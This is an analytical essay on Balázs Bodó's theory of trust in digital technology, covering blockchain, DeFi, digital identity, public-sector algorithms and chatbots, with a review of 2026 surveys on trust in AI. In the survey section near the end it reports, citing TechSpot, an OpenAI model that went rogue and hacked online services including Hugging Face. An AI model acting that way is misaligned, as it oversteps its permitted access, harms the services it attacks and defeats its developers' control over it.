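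A blockchain produces confidence by technical means. Cryptography ensures that only the holder of a private key can spend the funds at the matching address. The computers in the network must agree on a transaction before it enters the ledger, and they all run the same code, so no single participant can stop or alter that code. But these guarantees fail if a group controls more than half the network, so users still have to trust the people who run it.

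Courts have struggled to decide what blockchain developers owe to users. In the English *Tulip Trading* case, a company owned by Craig Wright, who called himself the inventor of Bitcoin, alleged that it had lost bitcoin worth £3 billion to thieves. It argued that Bitcoin's core developers had a duty to write a patch that would restore its access. The High Court said that owners could not realistically have entrusted their property to a changing and unidentified group of programmers. The Court of Appeal thought that such a duty might exist, because only the developers could fix the software.

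Bodó and de Filippi (2025), in *Trust in context*, apply the distinction to decentralised finance (DeFi), which uses smart contracts to provide services such as lending and trading. Bank customers rely on heavy regulation, limits on competition and long-standing expectations of how bankers behave, whereas DeFi users rely on code to enforce the rules. Bodó and de Filippi conclude that code is not enough, because software alone cannot solve the problems of bugs and scams. DeFi still needs rules against fraud and someone to govern the code, and it may need trusted intermediaries to attract its next generation of users.

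They see no reason to treat a service run by an identifiable company differently from any other intermediary. The European Union's regulation on crypto-assets broadly takes this approach, but it excludes fully decentralised services with no intermediary, which are the hard cases. The prediction about future users is also untested, since it comes from comparing two sets of institutions and not from asking people what would persuade them to use DeFi.

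### Digital identity and the work of maintaining trust

Bodó and Weigl make the more radical objection that even a trustless system that worked perfectly could do harm, because the work of maintaining trust also holds a community together. Their case study is digital identity. Governments traditionally provide identification through passports and registers, and companies such as Google and Meta now let people sign in to many services with one account. Both arrangements create large central stores of personal data, which thieves and intelligence agencies have exploited.

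Self-sovereign identity is meant to avoid this by letting people keep their own credentials in a digital wallet. Suppose a customer must prove to a wine shop that they are over 18. A public authority has already issued them a digitally signed credential containing their date of birth. The wallet uses it to produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the customer is old enough without revealing the date. The shop can check the authority's signature and a public list of cancelled credentials without having to contact the authority.

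According to Bodó and Weigl, each part of this design removes an occasion for trust. Tampering would show, so the shop need not trust the customer, who in turn need not trust the shop with personal data because it receives almost none. But Bodó and Weigl think that citizens lose something when code does the checking. People learn what to expect from each other and from institutions by dealing with them, complaining about them and holding them to account, and they would get less of this practice. Anonymous users with disposable identities also cannot easily form a community.

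Bodó and Weigl object for the same reason to counting a third of US employment as a "cost of trust". The estimate comes from a 2018 pilot study by Davidson, Novak and Potts, who estimated how much of their time people in selected professions, including managers, sales staff and transport workers, spend upholding trust. Bodó and Weigl could also have questioned the estimate itself, which depends heavily on which tasks count as upholding trust. A manager who checks a colleague's figures may be looking for honest mistakes, and would have to do so however much the two trusted each other.

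The argument about identity has a similar weakness. In the wine shop, the signature proves that the authority issued the credential, but the shop still relies on the authority to have recorded the right date of birth. Self-sovereign identity therefore removes less trust in institutions than either its supporters or Bodó and Weigl suggest. Showing a plastic card at a till also seems unlikely to do much for a community. Bodó and Weigl present no data on this and concede that the overall effect is hard to assess.

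Bodó and Weigl's best evidence is historical. From the 1980s, governments adopted business methods under the name New Public Management and began to treat citizens as customers. In a 2022 strategy paper they quote, the City of Amsterdam blames this approach for casting residents as self-interested people "who cannot be trusted and therefore must be checked". The city now wants to start from trust. This is one city's account of its own past, but it shows how a system built on control can reflect distrust of the people it serves.

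De Filippi and colleagues worry less than Bodó and Weigl about replacing trust, because they think a society with little trust may need more confidence to function. The two views can be reconciled, because Bodó and Weigl call trustless systems corrosive where social trust still exists. A country whose officials routinely take bribes therefore has less to lose from such systems than the Netherlands does. Such a country may also be less likely to adopt them. Bodó and Weigl doubt that an authoritarian state would give up control over its citizens' identities just to become trustworthy.

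### When public bodies rely on untrustworthy technology

*Maintaining trust in a technologized public sector* (Bodó and Janssen, 2022) examines how governments' heavy use of technology they do not make themselves affects trust in government. An earlier version, *Here Be Dragons* (2021), explains the mechanism. Private companies design, train and maintain most of the technical components of public services. Citizens deal with the public body, not its supplier, so if a system for detecting welfare fraud fails, they lose confidence in the government. Governments adopt such systems partly to protect public trust by making services look efficient and impartial, but this exposes that trust to failures they may not control.

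During the Covid lockdowns, schools quickly moved their teaching to commercial platforms. Bodó and Janssen worry that adopting products this quickly leaves little time to ask whether they suit the task. They also discuss plans for blockchain-based land registries, educational credentials and central bank currencies. Their article is a critical assessment and does not measure whether, or by how much, trust falls after a failure.

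Bodó and Janssen propose several policies to protect trust in government even if some of its technology proves fundamentally untrustworthy. But a government could also protect trust by concealing a fault, which would leave citizens trusting something that does not deserve it. The policies worth having are forms of what Bodó calls distrust management, such as an appeal to an official who can overrule the software. These limit the damage to citizens, and any benefit to the government's reputation follows from that.

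In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay large sums, sometimes over small errors in their paperwork. It selected applications for checks using a risk model that took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

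In his 2025 interview, Bodó said that the real problem was the failure of the institutions that should have stopped the discriminatory algorithm, though many people still blame the algorithm itself. The inquiry largely supports him, as it criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority and ministers. Parliament had passed a harsh law, and until 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's strict reading of it.

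Bodó describes a badly designed algorithm that brought down the Dutch government because nobody stopped it, but the demands for full repayment came from the law and from officials' interpretation of it. A fairer model would have spread suspicion more evenly, but families would still have been ruined. The scandal is also weak evidence for the argument about private suppliers, since the state itself made the decisions that did most of the harm. It bears more on Bodó's preferred remedy, because the Netherlands had independent courts, a free press and an elected parliament, and they still took years to correct the error.

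### From trustworthiness to risk

The parents in the Dutch scandal bore losses caused by other people's mistakes. Who bears such losses is the central question in Bodó, Weigl and Araujo's 2026 revision of the theory. They review recent research on how digital technologies affect trust between people and in institutions, and ask how trust mediators "succeed and fail to absorb and redistribute risks".

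If a home-sharing guest arrives to find that the flat does not exist, a platform that pays for a hotel absorbs the loss, while one that merely deletes the listing leaves it with the guest. Short-term lets may also bring noise and strangers into a building, which creates a risk for neighbours who never agreed to use the platform.

The 2021 article treated such shifts as one of several consequences of the new technologies and concentrated on whether trust mediators deserve trust. The 2026 article keeps the division between trust in people and trust in institutions, and it lets researchers study who receives refunds, who loses an account by mistake and who pays for fraud without first settling whether a company is benevolent.

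This improves on the 2021 conclusion, which applied to all mediators alike, because one platform may absorb far more risk than another. The older question still matters, since a company might compensate its users generously and still deceive them about what it does with their data. Much of the evidence on losses is also in the companies' own records, so researchers will have the same problems getting access as before.

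Bodó and colleagues call their findings a stepping stone towards new directions for a theory of trust in the digital society, so the revision is unfinished. Bodó has continued in the same direction, and his University of Amsterdam profile lists two 2026 talks on the regulation of risk, one of them about "first-, second-, and third-order risks" in the EU's rules for platforms.

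## How other researchers use the theory, and what it says about AI

### Borrowed terms and real engagement

Some researchers who cite Bodó's 2021 article take only a term or a sentence from it, and two texts misdescribe it. The University of Sydney's *Time for Trust?*, written for a research project on mediated trust, calls it a paper about the rise of blockchain. Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, quote Bodó on how technology turns trust into a commodity and apply the quotation to blockchains, though he was writing about reputation systems. The two differ in his scheme because a blockchain is supposed to make the other party's reputation irrelevant. The article's byline may have caused the confusion, since it lists Bodó's affiliation as the Blockchain & Society Policy Research Lab.

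Krüger and Wilson extend Bodó's worry about commodified trust to AI policy. They read more than 100 publications on AI, society and trust, mostly journal articles and government strategies, and looked at how the writers used the word "trust". They argue that AI policy increasingly treats trust as something the public ought to supply. Machine learning needs large amounts of data, and people provide that data when they use services they trust.

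Krüger and Wilson find this attitude in three forms. Some writers ask for blind trust. A 2017 World Economic Forum report said that "whether or not we are comfortable with AI may already be moot", then discussed how to build trust in it. Others treat trust as a natural resource, as the Nordic Council of Ministers did when it called trust "a type of gold" for its member countries. Still others value trust as a tool, as a Belgian coalition did when it warned that innovation would be "off the table" without public trust. Krüger and Wilson think all three forms leave out the question of whether AI systems deserve trust.

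Krüger and Wilson agree with Bodó that trust should follow from trustworthy behaviour, but they reject what they regard as his economic approach to commodification. They prefer a Marxist approach, which concentrates on power, and they study policy language instead of what platforms do with people's reputations. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Bodó also draws on Polanyi, a critic of market economics. The working paper in which he does so was published a month after Krüger and Wilson submitted their commentary in April 2021.

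Krüger and Wilson's case is strongest against the demand for blind trust and weaker against governments that want to benefit from trust they have earned. The German strategy they criticise is meant to make citizens trust AI through strict data protection, and so give European companies an advantage. They welcome the data protection but call the commercial use of trust a slippery slope. However, a company that protects data for profit could still protect it well, just as a restaurant that keeps its kitchen clean to attract customers still has a clean kitchen. Krüger and Wilson also chose their sample themselves and do not present it as strictly representative, so it shows that this way of writing exists but not how common it is.

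### Distrust as a subject of its own

Duenas-Cid and Calzati's literature review, *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies* (2023), engages with the theory most thoroughly. It separates trust in technology, such as a voter's trust in an online voting system, from trust through technology, such as a traveller's trust in a host found on a platform. Duenas-Cid and Calzati consider Bodó's theory of trust through technology the most complete they know of. They also adopt his claim that globalisation and digitalisation have caused a crisis of trust, but offer no new evidence for it.

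Duenas-Cid and Calzati criticise how Bodó treats distrust. They think that trust and distrust have different causes and can exist side by side, whereas researchers often treat them as opposite ends of one scale. According to one study they cite, people may trust someone merely because they have seen no evidence against that person, while a few well-aimed facts can be enough to create distrust. They find that Bodó recognises the difference but treats distrust only as something to manage, and never analyses it alongside trust.

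The criticism is fair. Bodó defines distrust with some care, but he does not explain how digital technology creates it, or how it turns distrust of one party into trust in another. Duenas-Cid and Calzati cite research suggesting that people may trust machines more because they distrust other people. Bodó comes close to this idea when he describes blockchains as a response to seemingly untrustworthy intermediaries, but he does not develop it.

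It would also complicate his remedy. An audit that finds a serious fault may mean that fewer users trust the platform, at least for a while. That would be a good result if their trust had been misplaced, but anyone who judges oversight by whether trust rises would count it as a failure.

Duenas-Cid and Calzati state Bodó's conclusion more strongly than he did. In their summary, platforms and blockchains "are not trustworthy" because they are disruptive, unregulated or based on untested technology, but Bodó offered this only as the worst case.

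### Ideas, interests and spokespeople

The University of Sydney's project calls the way trust works today "mediated trust". *Time for Trust?* combines Bodó's theory with Schäfer's work on science in the media, which pointed out that the public may or may not trust an intermediary itself. It considers Bodó's questions about systems and institutions, but also how the public sees a technology, including whether people find the vision behind it attractive and its spokespeople credible. It predicts that the image of AI as the product of profit-driven "tech bros" will hold back AI's development and prompt strict regulation.

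In *Mediated Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Terry Flew, a media scholar at Sydney, uses ideas, interests and institutions to explain how mediated trust evolved. Flew argues that ideas did much to shape the institutions of the early internet, while powerful companies were already trying to steer policy on AI. The point about the early internet fits Bodó's view that people originally trusted digital technology for ideological reasons. The companies' influence on AI policy adds a problem, because Bodó wants governments to supply much of the outside control, and companies that influence the rules can weaken that control before it starts.

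*Time for Trust?* also makes a useful criticism of British and Australian policy documents. Officials describe trust as a driver of AI adoption, but they often use "trust in AI" to mean only that systems meet technical standards or that companies are seen to assess risks. Meeting a standard is neither necessary nor sufficient for a company or product to be trusted.

### AI as mediator and as trustee

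AI can have two roles in Bodó's theory. It is a trust mediator when it ranks, scores or summarises others, as when a search engine orders websites or a bank's software rates a borrower. It is a trustee when people rely on it directly, for example by following its medical advice. In the 2021 article, technology becomes a trustee largely because it is a mediator, since a search engine's ranking is only as trustworthy as the search engine. Bodó argues there that the institutions around such a trustee are incomplete, and that this can damage trust between the people who rely on it.

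People now rely on AI in situations where it hardly mediates anything. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter or fix a spreadsheet is not deciding whether to trust a third person. Competence, benevolence and integrity still make sense as tests because they concern the trusted party itself, but reputation, control and insight are much less useful because they describe how technology helps one party trust another. The user does not know whose writing went into the chatbot's training data and cannot choose which of those writers to trust, even if one could argue that the chatbot mediates between them and the user.

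Bodó's own remarks on AI are scattered and mostly short. In his post for the London School of Economics, he mentioned the British government's "grading AI", which went wrong during the pandemic, as a case where a faulty system might reduce trust in the government. He proposed making such technologies more trustworthy and abandoning those that cannot be made so. This advice is sensible for exam grades, which teachers can award themselves, but much harder to follow for search engines. Bodó also does not explain who should decide that a technology cannot be made trustworthy.

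Bodó's harshest comment is in *questions on trust* (Bodo, 2025), a message inviting readers of nettime, a mailing list for internet criticism, to a conference on trust in Amsterdam. He argues that technology companies are the only actors left that operate on a planetary scale, and that trust requires some agreement in society about the future and how to reach it. In his view, these companies cannot produce this agreement and apparently do not want to. He says they instead produce "dissensus", "or in the case of AI tech, nonsense".

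An informal message does not need the evidence that an article would, but it shows how far his views had hardened. In it, he calls the technologies and other institutions that now mediate trust "fundamentally untrustworthy", whereas in the 2021 article he had left that as one of two possibilities. His demand for agreement is also new, and it fits poorly with his account of distrust management, since courts and contracts are useful precisely because they let people who disagree about the future do business. AI models still make things up, but they have improved so much since early 2025 that "nonsense" no longer describes most of what they produce.

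### A chatbot that answers from the news

Bodó's article appeared two years before ChatGPT, so applying its three tests to a chatbot goes beyond what he wrote. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the local hospital will close its emergency department. The chatbot finds four news articles and writes a paragraph with links to two of them. It is a mediator because it has chosen and condensed what the newspapers reported, and a trustee because the user may well read only the paragraph.

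Competence here means that the paragraph matches the articles and leaves out nothing important. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025) report in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* that GPT-4's accuracy was below 80% in every category of OpenAI's own tests, published in 2023. They also cite a 2024 study that found errors in 30% to 90% of the references chatbots gave to scientific papers, some of which were to papers that did not exist. These models are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

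Carson and colleagues also argue that users cannot tell which answers are wrong, because a model does not record where it learned something. This applies to answers from training data, whereas the hospital answer comes with links, so the user can open two of the articles and compare. Omissions are harder to notice. If one of the unlinked articles reported that the hospital had reversed its decision, the user could not tell from the answer.

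A user who checks only a few of a chatbot's answers will probably miss an occasional error, as on the platform in the invented example. An organisation could do much better by asking the chatbot several hundred questions and grading the replies. Updates and personal settings would still limit what the organisation learned, but it would not need the company's records. Bodó's claim that outsiders cannot establish competence is therefore weaker for chatbots than for the platforms he had in mind.

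Benevolence is harder to check. Carson and colleagues point out that free services collect users' data, while some companies charge extra for privacy. The companies disclose their training data only in broad categories, partly because details could expose them to claims over copyright or discrimination. In the hospital example, a company might prefer newspapers it has a licensing deal with. The user could not know this, and even an outside tester who noticed the pattern could not easily tell whether the deal caused it.

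Integrity partly concerns whether a company does what it promises, and outsiders have some evidence about this. Carson and colleagues accuse AI companies of marketing their products as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for mistakes. Disclaimers are common in many industries and do not prove bad faith. But if a product's mistake sends a user to a closed emergency department, the disclaimer helps to leave the loss with the user. Bodó and colleagues put this kind of shift at the centre of their 2026 revision.

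Shared values, the other part of Bodó's integrity test, are little help in judging an answer about opening hours, but they matter more when the news is politically contested. Duenas-Cid and Calzati similarly think that ChatGPT's opacity damages its trustworthiness most on subjects open to personal interpretation. No summary of an argument about abortion or immigration will reflect every reader's values, so it would be fairer to require the chatbot to represent the main positions accurately.

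### What surveys of trust in AI measure

Surveys usually measure how people feel about chatbots, which none of these tests does. Lahiri's Euronews article *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that the public was wary of AI and trusted its makers even less. The main figures about AI come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, by McClain and Park (2026) of the Pew Research Center. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

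Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The question did not mention trust, and someone could be very concerned because they think AI is competent enough to take their job. Lahiri correctly describes the share of mostly concerned Americans as "up sharply" from 37% in 2021 to 52%, but it had already reached 50% in June 2025. If the 2025 survey was about as precise as the new one, the margin of error for the change between them is around 2.5 points, so the latest rise may be chance.

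The figures about AI's makers come from a poll of 1,088 people by CNBC and Generation Lab. Lahiri does not give the respondents' ages, but TechSpot reports that they were between 18 and 34, so the poll cannot support a claim about the public as a whole. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35% trusting him to act responsibly on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg followed with 31%, 30% and 29%, which are too close for the order to mean much. Palantir's Alex Karp did worst, with 81% distrusting him.

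Two other surveys ask about trust more directly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked Americans how much they trust AI, and Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) asked whether they trust businesses to use it responsibly.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
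| CNBC and Generation Lab, 2026 | 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 | Trust in nine technology leaders | At least 65% distrusted each of them |
| Morning Consult, May 2026 | Americans | Trust in AI itself | 36% not at all, 27% a little, 22% some, 15% a lot |
| Bentley University, 2026 | US adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 79% of those aged 18 to 29 did not trust them |

Morning Consult reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, but this figure includes everyone who trusts it "a little". The rise in the share who do not trust AI at all is more telling. It went from 27% in August 2025 to 36% nine months later.

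Trust in Bodó's sense is a willingness to cooperate, which is closer to behaviour than to an opinion. Someone who tells a pollster that they do not trust AI at all, and then asks a chatbot about a rash, is cooperating with it. They may be careful and check the answer with a pharmacist, which Bodó would call distrust, or they may have little choice. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the survey answer alone.

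Low trust also doesn't show that AI is untrustworthy, just as Facebook users' trust didn't show that Meta deserved it. Judging trustworthiness requires looking at what systems and companies do. TechSpot mentions that an OpenAI model went rogue and hacked several online services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later said that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's "critical" hacking abilities. The incident is evidence that OpenAI is not competent at controlling its models, while the delay counts modestly in the company's favour. Altman's 31% doesn't show how respondents weighed the two, or whether they had heard of either.

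### Public trust and the wider network

McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, argue that public trust in generative AI depends on politicians, news organisations, universities and government bodies as well as on the technology itself. They draw on actor-network theory, which studies how people, organisations and objects shape one another through their interactions. They regard generative AI as an active participant in society because it can imitate human communication and contribute to common knowledge. In their view, the European Commission's approach is therefore too narrow, as it tries to make the AI industry more trustworthy through technical and legal measures.

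Bodó wants institutions to hold technology to account so that people have good reason to trust it. McIntyre and colleagues, whose account is separate from Bodó's, think policymakers must first deal with "post-truth" politics and restore trust in democratic institutions. They have a point, because a regulator whom nobody believes cannot reassure anyone about AI. But a law that lets injured users claim compensation would protect them even if they never came to trust the government that passed it, so such laws need not wait for trust to be restored. Restoring public confidence without such protections could leave people trusting AI more while the products stayed the same.

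### Where outside accountability could come from

The CNBC poll also suggests that a guardian people accept is hard to find. Although most respondents distrusted every technology leader on the list, only 36% thought an independent expert body should set the rules for AI. Europeans seem keener on control in general. In a survey for the European Commission that Lahiri cites, 84% agreed that AI and robots need careful management, but it is much easier to agree with this than to choose who should manage them.

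Carson and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that American AI companies decide for themselves how much to disclose. The European Union has since begun to change this for one kind of use by designating ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. The designation is meant for uses like the hospital question, where the chatbot searches the news. Auditors could ask how the company selects its sources, and researchers could apply for the records needed to check for a bias towards licensed newspapers.

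Designating a chatbot as a search engine is based on its role as a mediator. The case for doing so is much weaker when a user asks the chatbot to interpret a blood test and it answers without searching, although a mistake could do more harm. When AI acts as a trustee, accountability would have to come from other laws or from the professions whose work it takes over.

Krüger and Wilson mention that it could help public services to keep human and AI services running side by side, so that each can be used to check and improve the other. A welfare office could compare its software's decisions with its caseworkers' and look into the differences without access to the supplier's code. But it would have to keep paying the caseworkers, and offices often buy the software to save that money.
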